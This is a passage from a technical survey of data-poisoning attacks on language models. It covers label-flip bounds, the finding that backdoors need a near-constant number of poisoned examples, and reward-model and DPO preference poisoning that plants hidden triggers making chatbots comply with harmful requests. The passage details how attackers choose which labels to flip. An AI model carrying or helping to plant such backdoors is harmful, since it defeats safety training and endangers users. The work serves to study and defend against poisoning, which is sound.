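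| Dataset | Training labels | Upper bound on flips | Lower bound on flips | Attacker's label obtained after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 11 (0.8%) | 0.03 | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 38 (2.9%) | 0.7 | 55% |
| Essay scores | 11,678 | 351 (3.0%) | 0 | 22% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 (3.2%) | 87 | 33% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 891 (9.3%) | 0.1 | 54% |
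| Sentiment of tweets | 18,000 | 4,256 (24%) | 8 | 100% |
| Loan decisions | 11,200 | 3,548 (32%) | 111 | 93% |

The last column shows how often a classifier trained on the flipped labels gave the target the attacker's label. This happened only 17% of the time for the digits, where the bound looks most alarming. In the five datasets with the lowest bounds relative to their size, success ranged from 17% to 55%, compared with 54% to 100% in the other ten. A small upper bound shows that a few flips could be enough for some linear classifier to give the target the attacker's label, but ordinary training often produces a different classifier that does not.

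The high bounds also need care, because the definition counts every label the linear classifier disagrees with, including those it would have missed without any attack. The classifier already gets many tweets wrong, so the figure of 4,256 overstates how many labels an attacker would have to change. The lower bounds averaged less than one label on 11 of the 15 datasets, which offers little reassurance, but they were much more useful for some individual inputs. In the census data, about 5% of the test cases had a guaranteed minimum of more than 500 flips, although the median was zero.

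The hate speech data, from a white supremacist forum, most closely resemble a safety boundary. Changing the decision on one post took at most about 900 label flips on average, or 9% of the labels, and worked about half the time. That is a lot of labels for one post, so an attacker would do better to look for posts with unusually low bounds or to use a trigger.

### Count or share

The limits described so far are proportional to the size of the dataset, so if a developer doubles the clean data, the attacker has to double the poison. In experiments with triggers, the amount of poison needed has scaled very differently.

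In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

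The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In a second set of experiments, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, not their share of the data.

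The same paper reports fine-tuning experiments that are closer to safety labels. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. Varying the dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. On their fitted curve, the required number grows roughly as $\log\log n$, where $n$ is now the size of the fine-tuning set, and a dataset 100 times larger requires only three or four more poisoned examples.

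Training settings mattered more than dataset size. In experiments that taught GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch languages, lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model, raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

These findings are consistent with the earlier limits. The lethal dose conjecture concerns the best possible defence, and ordinary training may fail with far fewer poisoned examples than that defence could tolerate. More importantly, clean data almost never contain the trigger, so they rarely correct what the model learns about it from the poison. In the opening example, it is as if the attacker had added an eleventh score that no honest person had ever labelled, and more honest labels at the other ten would do little to correct it.

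Even when the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant in one setting, it does not apply to every setting. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor in a small model fine-tuned to recognise malicious instructions hidden in text. The backdoor's average success rate rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to more than 90% with 23 or 24. Between those counts, the choice of examples mattered a great deal, and some sets of 22 produced a working backdoor while others did not.

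*SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor meant to make a 4-billion-parameter agent secretly call a tool. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number needed varied at least thirtyfold between these two backdoors, although the models and the thresholds for success also differed.

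Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour that had to survive several later stages of clean training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the behaviour appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data.

The figure of 250 may not apply directly to safety labels. Anthropic, which took part in the pretraining study, calls the gibberish backdoor low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier work had found harder to achieve. The poisoned documents were also much longer than labels, averaging about 1,680 tokens, several hundred of which demonstrated the behaviour directly.

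Later safety training may undo the damage. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-Turbo models with the language-switching backdoor and trained them further on German questions answered in English, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 examples brought the attack's success below 30%. Similar training brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But these examples directly opposed the behaviour the attacker had planted, and a developer who does not know what the attacker wants may not have such examples.

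The fine-tuning experiment on harmful requests also could not show whether a large surplus of correct refusals would have protected the model. The researchers included one correct refusal for every poisoned example and varied only the amount of ordinary, harmless data, which teaches a model little about refusing. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor worked despite about 49 correct refusals for every corrupted example, because the correct refusals did not contain the trigger.

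Flipping labels without a trigger is a weaker attack, because correct labels on similar requests directly contradict the false ones. Its success probably depends on the share of false labels among similar examples, rather than in the whole dataset. If a developer has 500 correct labels on requests about counterfeiting, the attacker would have to corrupt many more labels than if the developer had 50. The extra 450 might make almost no difference against an attack that uses a hidden trigger.

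## How far can flipped preference labels move a model?

An attacker who can only flip preference labels needs to flip very few to change how a model scores one response, but far more to change its general behaviour. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped 0.3% of the labels in a safety dataset, without using a trigger. The reward model then scored the response it had previously rated worst above every other response they compared it with. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that making a chatbot broadly harmful without a trigger could require flipping as much as 25% of the labels, even when the attacker chose influential pairs.

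Part of the gap exists because few correct labels contradict the false ones when the target is one response, and many do when it is a whole pattern of behaviour. Which pairs the attacker flips also matters.

### Why a flip always has the same effect

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study log-linear models trained with DPO. In a log-linear model, every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a fixed list of features $\psi(x,y)$, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$ on those features:

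$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\psi(x,y')\cdot\theta}}$$

The denominator is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the DPO loss. What remains depends only on the difference between their features, $\Delta\psi = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$, and on how far the weights have moved from the reference weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. The model gives the recorded label the probability

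$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta\psi\cdot(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

and the loss on the pair is $-\log p$. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For one pair, the gradient is

$$-\beta(1-p)\,\Delta\psi \ \text{ with the original label,}\qquad +\beta p\,\Delta\psi \ \text{ with the flipped one.}$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives $\beta p\,\Delta\psi + \beta(1-p)\,\Delta\psi = \beta\,\Delta\psi$. The probability $p$, which was the only part that depended on the current weights, cancels. Flipping a pair therefore shifts its gradient by the same vector throughout training.

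### A dataset with two features

Suppose that the first feature measures how clearly a response refuses, the second measures how long it is, and $\beta$ is 1. The dataset has 36 pairs:

| What the label prefers | Pairs | $\Delta\psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| A clear refusal over a full answer to a harmful request | 8 | (1, 0) |
| A clear refusal over a slightly vaguer one | 20 | (0.2, 0) |
| A long answer over a short one, on a harmless question | 4 | (0, 1) |
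| A short answer over a long one, on a harmless question | 4 | (0, −1) |

An attacker wants preference training to leave the model's weights unchanged. At the starting weights, $p$ is one half for every pair, so each pair contributes half its vector to the push on the model. The length comparisons cancel out, leaving a total push of (6, 0) towards refusal. To cancel this push, the attacker must flip pairs whose vectors add up to (6, 0).

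Six flips in the first row are enough. A flip in the second row has a fifth of the effect, and flipping all twenty labels in that row reaches only (4, 0). Flips in the last two rows don't affect refusals. Someone flipping labels at random would need to flip about 18, half the dataset.

Side effects can increase the number of flips an attacker needs. If the refusals in the first row were also longer than the answers, with a difference of (1, 0.5), six flips there would also teach the model to be brief. The attacker would need a seventh flip, of a pair whose label prefers the short answer, to undo the change in length.

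With twice as many pairs of each kind, the original attack would take twelve flips. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who add new pairs to a dataset. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, it found that the number needed also grows linearly with the original data. With triggers, however, the number needed stayed nearly constant.

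### Choosing flips, and proving that none will do

The same reasoning works for any target weights $\theta^\dagger$. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the target. The attack succeeds exactly if the flipped pairs satisfy

$$\sum_{i\ \text{flipped}} \beta\,\Delta\psi_i = -g^\dagger$$

The loss in this setting penalizes moving away from the reference weights, so it has a single lowest point. If the flipped labels make the gradient zero at the target, the target is that lowest point and training ends there. If the gradient at the target is only close to zero, training ends nearby.

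The attacker must now pick a few vectors from a fixed collection that add up to a given total. Deciding whether any selection works is NP-hard in general. Yang and colleagues offer two approximate methods. The first is a greedy method that repeatedly takes the pair whose vector lines up best with what remains of the total. The second treats the task as finding a nearby point on a high-dimensional grid, and is too slow for all but small datasets.

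They tried both methods on 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using features from DistilBERT, a small language model, with its weights frozen. They flipped seven labels at random, computed the resulting target, and tested whether each method could recover the seven flips. Both did, and the greedy one took about a seventh of a millisecond. Because the target came from actual flips, it was guaranteed to be reachable, so the test provides little evidence about whether seven flips could make a model harmful.

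In a larger test with 401 pairs and ten flips, the greedy method picked more wrong pairs when many vectors pointed in similar directions, but the models trained on its choices ended up about as close to the target as before. Different sets of flips can have nearly the same effect, at least on datasets this small, so an attacker has little need to find the best set.

The vectors also let a defender prove that some attacks are impossible. No feature list in this model is longer than 1, so no flip shifts the gradient by more than $2\beta$, and the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. Two further tests take the actual pairs into account. No attack with $K$ flips can hit the target exactly if either of these holds:

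$$\|g^\dagger\| > \sqrt{K}\,\|V\| \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|g^\dagger\|^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big)$$

$V$ is the matrix whose columns are the shift vectors, and $\|V\|$ is the greatest length it can give a vector of length 1. $B$ is the length of the longest shift vector. The coherence $\mu$ measures how closely the two most similar shift vectors line up, from 0 if all are perpendicular to 1 if any two are parallel.

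In the 36-pair example, $\|g^\dagger\|$ is 6. The simplest bound gives a minimum of three flips. The test with $\|V\|$, which is about 2.97, shows that four flips are not enough, because 2 × 2.97 is just under 6. The coherence test also rules out five, since $B$ and $\mu$ are both 1 and 5² is less than 6². The true minimum is six, so the coherence test gives the exact bound in this example.

If the vectors were perpendicular and equal in length, that test would rule out every attack with up to 35 flips. Similar pairs make attacks easier because their flips reinforce one another. In the Stanford data, a random subset of 401 pairs had a coherence of 0.81, and a subset selected for variety had 0.26.

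A certificate of this kind covers only one target. If a defender proves that 50 flips cannot produce a particular harmful model, they may still produce another, and there are far too many to check one by one. The tests are also inconclusive when a target meets neither condition, since it may still be out of the attacker's reach.

### The cheapest route to the same model

Eighteen random flips and six chosen ones both add up to (6, 0) in the example, so they train exactly the same model. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) uses this observation to reduce the amount of flipping any existing attack needs. The method lets the attacker adjust the probability that a label favours one response, which is roughly what an attacker could do by controlling a few of the several people labelling each pair. Because flips no longer have to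 be whole, standard software can find the exact minimum amount of flipping.

Their main analysis concerns a reward model with $n$ fixed features and a trainable linear layer on top, learning from $N$ pairs. Let $d$ be the list of $N$ label changes that some attack makes, and let $\Phi$ be the table whose $i$-th column holds the feature difference for pair $i$. The trained reward model depends on the changes only through the $n$ sums $\Phi d$. The attacker can therefore look for a cheaper list $\zeta$ with the same sums:

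$$\min_\zeta \|\zeta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi d$$

with every label's probability staying between 0 and 1. If the cost $\|\zeta\|$ is the sum of the absolute changes, it counts flips.

Each feature adds an equation that the attack with fewer flips must satisfy, while each pair adds a label that the attacker can adjust. The example has two equations and 36 adjustable labels, so the attacker has plenty of room to reduce the number of flips. If there were as many independent features as pairs, $\zeta$ would have to equal $d$ and no reduction would be possible. Kusaka and colleagues also prove that if one fixed set of features can express everything another can, moving to the richer set never reduces the number of flips an attack needs.

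Their bounds use $Pd$, the part of the attack that the features can register. Here $P$ is the projection onto the rows of $\Phi$, and the rest of $d$ is wasted effort because it changes none of the sums. When cost means the number of flips, the minimum is at least

$$\frac{\text{sum of the squared entries of } Pd}{\text{largest absolute entry of } Pd}$$

If $Pd$ keeps every probability between 0 and 1, the attacker can use it directly, so the minimum is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Otherwise, the upper bound comes from a mixture of $Pd$ and $d$, and it never exceeds the total label change in the original attack. For the 18 random flips, $Pd$ changes each label in the first row by 0.68 and each in the second by 0.14. The lower bound is 6 and the upper bound is 8.2. On synthetic data with random features, the two bounds differed by a factor of three or four.

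To test the method on language models, they started from RankPoison, an attack introduced in *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023). It was designed to make a chatbot write longer answers, which cost more because providers often charge by the token. RankPoison uses only pairs in which the shorter response is labeled as preferred. It keeps the pairs whose flips would change the reward model's loss least, then flips those with the greatest difference in length.

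In the original experiment, Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in a preference dataset and trained LLaMA-7B on it with RLHF. The average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86. When they instead flipped the same number of labels at random among pairs where the shorter response had won, the average was 74 tokens.

The effect on safety was almost the reverse. An automatic classifier labeled 7.4% of the clean model's answers harmful, compared with 9.9% after RankPoison and 13.7% after the random flips. The random flips nearly doubled the share of harmful answers, although they weren't aimed at safety. RankPoison did less damage because it was designed to avoid flipping the safety comparisons, where a drop in quality might have exposed the attack.

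Kusaka and colleagues used RankPoison to flip 5% of the labels, then applied their own method to reduce the number of flips, training three models with DPO. The method removed 20–30% of the flips on a dataset of 160,800 pairs and 8–13% on one of 73,907. It removed none on a dataset of 3,820, where the models had more features than there were training pairs. This pattern fits the theory, but the savings are modest. Even with the largest saving, an attacker must still flip about 5,600 of the 160,800 labels, and some of that saving weakened the attack. On the largest dataset, the smallest model's answers grew by 27% after the reduction, compared with 55% before.

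### What holds only for linear models

When DPO trains a whole neural network, a flip shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but that amount changes as the network's weights change. Yang and colleagues show that an attacker can compute these shifts at the target and choose flips that cancel the gradient there. Training could then stop at the target, but it may well settle somewhere else. The fixed shift, the guarantee that training reaches the target and the proofs that no $K$ flips suffice apply only to the log-linear case.

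The same identity holds for a reward model with linear features, without the factor $\beta$. But RLHF then trains the chatbot on the reward model's scores in a separate stage, which may amplify or reduce an error in those scores.

The minimum-cost bounds also hold only if the model's features stay frozen. If training can change the features, attacks may become easier. In the worst case that Kusaka and colleagues consider, the network rearranges its features so that the $n$ equations collapse into one, and an attack needs far fewer flipped labels. They think this case is too pessimistic in practice, because nothing ensures that training would find such an arrangement. A large model's many features therefore offer some protection in theory, but nobody yet knows how much of it remains under full training.

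Each flip shifts the gradient by $\beta\,\Delta\psi$, so a small $\beta$ weakens flipped labels and correct labels by the same factor. In the 36-pair example, an attacker would therefore need six flips whatever the value of $\beta$. A small $\beta$ also lets training move the model further from the reference, whichever way the labels point. In experiments with backdoors, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that lowering $\beta$ made poisoning more effective.

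### Picking out the safety labels

Real datasets do not label which responses are refusals, so *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses information inside the reward model instead. *SAFER* trains reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, then trains a sparse autoencoder. This second network re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as refusing to give illegal guidance or using insulting language.

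The researchers searched 16,384 features for those whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected responses. GPT-4o rated how closely each top candidate related to safety, and 32 received the highest rating. The researchers then scored each preference pair by how much more the preferred response activated the safe features, and how much less it activated the unsafe ones, than the rejected response did. A high score marks a pair that teaches safety strongly, much like the first row of the example.

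The researchers flipped the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. For comparison, they flipped random pairs, and pairs whose two responses a clean reward model scored furthest apart. The scores below come from RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. Without poisoning, the smaller model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on ordinary chat, and the larger one scored 94.9 and 89.1.

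| Model | Pairs flipped | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 0.5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| 1 billion | widest reward gap | 89.9 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 57.5 |
| 1 billion | highest safety score | 83.1 | 71.8 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| 3 billion | random | 94.7 | 93.9 | 90.2 | 84.6 |
| 3 billion | widest reward gap | 93.2 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 54.5 |
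| 3 billion | highest safety score | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

About 500 chosen flips raised the smaller model's safety error rate from 7.7% to 16.9% but barely changed its chat score. Ten times as many random flips did not visibly harm safety. A developer who tested only general ability would have missed the damage from the chosen flips and might have worried about the model trained on random ones.

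The method that used reward gaps also damaged safety, but it severely reduced chat performance too. A pair can have a wide gap for many reasons, so flipping it affects much more than safety. Asking a language model to pick the pairs also worked badly. Flipping the 5% of pairs chosen by GPT-4o-mini lowered the smaller model's safety score by less than half a point and its chat score by more than 12.

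Even with 5% of labels flipped, the smaller model still ranked about 72% of safety comparisons correctly, so the flips made its boundary less accurate without reversing it. With other autoencoder settings, the score fell to about 63%. Shi and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the poisoned reward models, so it is unclear how much of the damage users would have seen. Their attacker also had access to the full dataset and a reward model already trained on it.

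A defender can use the same scores to choose which pairs to remove. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% raised the safety score to 94.2 for the smaller model and 96.5 for the larger, and slightly improved chat scores. Removing 4% at random gave safety scores of 93.0 and 94.3. The gains are small, and random changes to the data sometimes moved the smaller model's score by a point. But for the larger model, removing the lowest-scoring pairs beat random removal at every rate from 2% to 10%.

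Some of the removed pairs probably had wrong labels. In one low-scoring example in the paper, the preferred response gives advice on exploiting someone's personal information, and the rejected one discourages it. In another, the preferred response gives tips on how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and the rejected one is a refusal that took the phrase literally. The second label is right, and boundary-defining examples like it stop a model from refusing harmless requests. Shi and colleagues suspect that heavier removal throws out rare boundary cases, since the improvement peaked at 4% removal.

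### One response, or all of them

The 2024 experiment with the 0.3% rate chose pairs more simply. To promote a response, Wu and colleagues flipped the pairs whose losing response most resembled it, either in the reward model's internal representation or in reward score. They flipped about 90 of the dataset's 30,000 labels. Demoting the best-rated response worked equally well, and accuracy on ordinary test pairs hardly changed. The result comes from a single run on LLaMA-7B.

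According to Wu and colleagues, few flips are needed because the dataset covers a limited set of prompts and responses, so many of its responses are nearly identical. Flipping the pairs that contain close copies of the target response reverses most of the evidence about it. The effect also persisted after reinforcement learning. Flipping 1% of labels raised the rate at which the chatbot gave a randomly chosen response from less than 1% to 93%, and flipping 5% raised it to 99%.

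The attacks were weaker on data with less repetition. The same study trained reward models on the movements of simulated robots. With 10% of labels flipped, promotion succeeded about 90% of the time for a hopping robot, but only a little over half the time for a walking robot and for a robotic arm.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried something harder, making a chatbot give harmful answers on many subjects. They trained three models of about 7 billion parameters with DPO on 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. In their best attack, they first trained a model on the unflipped data, then flipped the pairs whose correct label that model had learned most firmly. On Mistral 7B, flipping 25% of the pairs this way did as much damage as flipping 50% at random.

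Flipping 50% of the labels at random leaves them no better than coin tosses, so flipping the chosen 25% came close to cancelling the preference training. Choosing which labels to flip reduced the number needed, as in the 36-pair example, where six chosen flips replaced 18 random ones, though the reduction here was proportionally smaller. The attack would still take more than 10,000 false labels, which the researchers consider impractical.

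### RLHF or DPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues are better known for finding that DPO is easier to poison than RLHF with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that RLHF commonly uses. They report that DPO can be poisoned by corrupting 0.5% of the preference pairs, while PPO requires at least 4%. Both figures are for backdoor attacks, and the PPO figure comes from an earlier study by other researchers. When the pairs were chosen at random, both methods required about the same amount of poison, 4–5%. DPO was easier to poison only when the attacker chose influential pairs, which had not helped against PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages of learning make it harder to predict which pairs will matter.

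For flips without a trigger, the evidence does not show whether RLHF or DPO is more robust. In theory, both methods produce the same optimal chatbot from the same labels, so identical flips should move both equally far, and any difference must come from imperfect training. The experiments cannot show how large that difference is, because the attacks had different aims. Flipping 1% of labels was enough against RLHF when the aim was a single response, while DPO required about 25% when the aim was general harmfulness. None of these studies flipped the same labels for both methods and compared the resulting chatbots. The largest model they trained had 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading chatbots have.

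## Can corrupted preferences plant a hidden trigger?

Corrupted preferences can plant a hidden trigger, and doing so takes far fewer false labels than the 10,000 or more that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to make a chatbot broadly harmful without one. When they added a trigger to the prompts of the flipped pairs, about 212 carefully chosen pairs made the chatbot clearly more harmful whenever the trigger appeared. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its answers to prompts with the trigger at 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.3 when the researchers picked the same number of pairs at random.

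The best pairs to corrupt differ from model to model. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma. An attacker who cannot study the target model or a close relative would probably have to corrupt pairs at random, which took about 1,700 to 2,100 pairs.

### A boundary with a condition

Correct labels do little to counter flipped ones on marked prompts, because the model can learn one rule for prompts with the trigger and another for the rest. A toy model with two weights shows how this happens. Let $a$ be how strongly the model favours refusing a harmful request, and let $b$ be an adjustment that applies only when the trigger is present. With $\beta$ equal to 1, the model prefers the refusal with probability

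$$\sigma(a)\ \text{ on ordinary prompts,}\qquad \sigma(a+b)\ \text{ on marked ones.}$$

Suppose 95 pairs correctly prefer the refusal and 5 have flipped labels. If no prompt contains a trigger, the fit depends on $a$ alone, and the best fit prefers the refusal with 95% probability on every prompt. If only the 5 flipped pairs contain the trigger, a large positive $a$ and a negative $b$ of even larger magnitude fit all 100 labels. The model then refuses nearly every harmful request without the trigger and complies with nearly every one that contains it.

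The model learns the second rule late. At first, both weights are zero and every pair pushes with a strength of one half. The net push is 45 upwards on $a$ but only 2.5 downwards on $b$, so the model initially becomes more likely to refuse marked requests too. Once it refuses ordinary requests almost every time, the correct pairs hardly push at all, and the flipped pairs have the larger effect on marked prompts. This may be why longer training strengthens these attacks. With 212 chosen pairs, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the harmfulness rating rose from 2.1 after two passes through the data to 3.4 after five.

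A safety test that doesn't include the trigger measures only $\sigma(a)$, which can be close to 1 whatever $b$ is. The tester would have to guess the trigger, and almost anything can serve as one. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried seven strings, the shortest a single token, and all seven corrupted a reward model about equally well.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

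Rando and Tramèr imagined a dishonest labeller who writes prompts containing a trigger and marks the more harmful response as the better one. They simulated this by corrupting some of the 42,537 pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data, which Pathmanathan and colleagues also used later. They then trained reward models and chatbots based on LLaMA-2. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the harmless response higher, and whether the chatbot trained on its scores had a working backdoor.

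| Corrupted pairs | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Backdoor in the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.1% | 73.3% | no |
| 425 (1%) | 74.6% | 42.3% | no |
| 1,276 (3%) | 74.1% | 38.2% | only with longer training |
| 2,127 (5%) | 74.4% | 28.2% | yes |
| 4,253 (10%) | 74.1% | 27.2% | yes |

A reward model that reversed all its judgments whenever the trigger was present would score about 27%, so the last two rows show almost complete reversal. Accuracy without the trigger never fell. With the trigger present, as few as 212 pairs made the reward model rate the harmful response higher more than half the time.

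Corrupting the chatbot took about ten times as many pairs. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes its own responses instead of using the attacker's, so a reward for harmful answers has no effect until the chatbot happens to write one. A second round of reinforcement learning on the same prompts gave the attack more chances, and 1,276 pairs then produced a backdoor, though a weaker one. The same number also worked after a single round when all the corrupted prompts were about murder, but that backdoor had little effect on other subjects.

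Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, measured this bottleneck with an attack that used no trigger. They added pairs favouring responses that praised or criticised a particular target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. They put 3,500 of these in a dataset of 349,000 pairs (1%) and 2,000 in another of 44,000 (about 5%). An 11-billion-parameter chatbot then wrote 32 answers to each prompt and trained on the one the reward model scored highest. After three rounds, the attack worked for 18 of 24 combinations of target, attitude and dataset. In ten of them, the chatbot mentioned the target with the intended attitude in at least 95% of its answers, even where it was irrelevant. Users would soon notice that, which is one reason an attacker might prefer a trigger.

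The attack worked in every case where the fine-tuned chatbot already mentioned the target in the intended way in more than 5.3% of its answers. A clean reward model rarely chose such answers unless they made up most of the 32. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest drawing the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data from different sources.

DPO trains directly on the responses in the pairs, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the chatbot to write a harmful answer. But a model can learn a preference without acting on it. In an experiment from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the DPO pairs favoured responses with a negative attitude towards AI. Two models learned to prefer those responses in 98.7% and 99.6% of the corrupted training pairs, yet the attack succeeded on only 30% and 7% of new prompts. This can happen because DPO rewards a model for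 making one response more likely relative to another, and both can remain unlikely.

### Larger models are not reliably safer

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to compare 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. One attack taught models to mention a brand or political subject when a trigger was present, using about 4,800 corrupted pairs, or 3% of the dataset. Averaged over four subjects, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 8 percentage points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 31 in the 7-billion-parameter model, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In two other families, the increase was smaller in the larger model, falling from 67 points to 12 between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and from 2.3 to 0.7 between the 6- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Yi-1.5. Rando and Tramèr also found no protection from size, though they compared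 only two models.

The second attack in *PoisonBench* flipped the labels on 3,098 marked prompts (5%) to make answers worse in a chosen respect. Judged by the drop in helpfulness score on marked prompts, larger Qwen2.5 models look steadily more vulnerable. The score fell by 36 points in the smallest model and 56 in the largest. But larger models also scored higher without poisoning. The smallest model fell from 46 to about 10 and the 14-billion-parameter model from 65 to about 12, so the attack left them almost equally unhelpful.

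Fu and colleagues report that the effect grows log-linearly with the poisoning rate. For Llama 3 8B and one of the brands, their fitted curve puts mentions at about 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.12% when the attacker corrupts 0.5% of the pairs, and 4.5% when the attacker corrupts 3%. Each extra percentage point multiplies mentions by about four, so the first few hundred corrupted pairs have very little effect and later ones have much more. The fitted curves therefore seem less alarming than the paper's conclusion that even a little poison can change a model dramatically.

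A model can also learn a broader trigger than the one in the data. Fu and colleagues put a year in every prompt and corrupted only the pairs that mentioned either of two years. Llama 3 8B scored about 27 for helpfulness when the prompt mentioned one of those years and about 63 when it mentioned an earlier one. For two later years that never appeared in the training data, it scored 28 and 32. A defender who found the corrupted prompts and tested only their exact triggers would underestimate how often the backdoor could activate.

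Corrupting the supervised fine-tuning data worked better than corrupting preferences in all three models that Fu and colleagues compared. In Phi-2, a small model, corrupting preferences raised mentions by only 4 percentage points, while corrupting the fine-tuning data raised them by 86. But fine-tuning comes first, and later training may undo its effects.

### Two weak attacks can make a strong one

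Sanderson and colleagues studied the effect of poisoning both the fine-tuning and preference stages. They trained Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They corrupted a share of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning data. For the preference stage, they used the same harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr and flipped the labels on marked prompts. They then gave each finished model 250 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and checked its answers for compliance.

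Ninety corrupted refusals were enough to plant the fine-tuning backdoor, but clean preference training, using either DPO or RLHF with PPO, reduced its success rate to near zero in all four models. The success rate also stayed near zero when the fine-tuning data was clean and only the reward model was poisoned, with about 2,100 flipped pairs (5%).

Together, the two attacks worked on the larger models, but the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model resisted even with 10% of the reward model's pairs flipped. A likely explanation is the bottleneck that Baumgärtner and colleagues measured. Suppose the chatbot writes one answer to each of the 2,100 marked prompts. If it complies with one marked request in a thousand, the corrupted reward model has about two harmful answers to reward. If the fine-tuning poison has already taught the chatbot to comply 90% of the time, the reward model has about 1,900.

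The paper is unclear about which model produced the near-zero result for a poisoned reward model alone. The chart is labeled as the smallest Qwen3, but it also shows the combined attack succeeding, which according to the text never happened with that model. Tests on Llama 3 8B also support the result. In those tests, a clean reward model used as a judge scored answers to marked prompts distinctly lower only when both stages contained poison.

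With DPO, corrupted preferences could work alone, but fine-tuning poison reduced the number needed. These are the results for the smallest Qwen3:

| Corrupted fine-tuning examples | Corrupted preference pairs | Success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| up to 180 (4% of refusals) | none | 0% |
| none | about 638 (1.5%) | 92.8% |
| none | about 851 (2%) | 100% |
| about 22 (0.5%) | about 425 (1%) | 100% |
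| 90 (2%) | about 212 (0.5%) | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two contributions additive, although fine-tuning poison achieved nothing unless some preference pairs were also corrupted. They also treat the second and fourth rows as equal budgets of 1.5%, but this adds percentages of two datasets of very different sizes. One per cent of the refusals is 45 examples, while one per cent of the preference pairs is about 425. The split attack needed about 447 corrupted examples and the attack on preferences alone needed 638, so splitting was more efficient than the percentages suggest. The attack in the last row used the fewest corrupted examples of any that had an effect, although they describe it as a larger budget that did worse.

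The successful attacks in the older experiments targeted two stages of training. Rando and Tramèr used the corrupted pairs in fine-tuning as well as in the reward model, for simplicity, and so did Baumgärtner and colleagues. Rando and Tramèr add that their attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, but they give no figures, and Sanderson and colleagues found the opposite. The difference may come from the 4,500 explicit refusals in the newer study, which would make harmful answers rarer at the start of reinforcement learning, but the models and training settings also differed.

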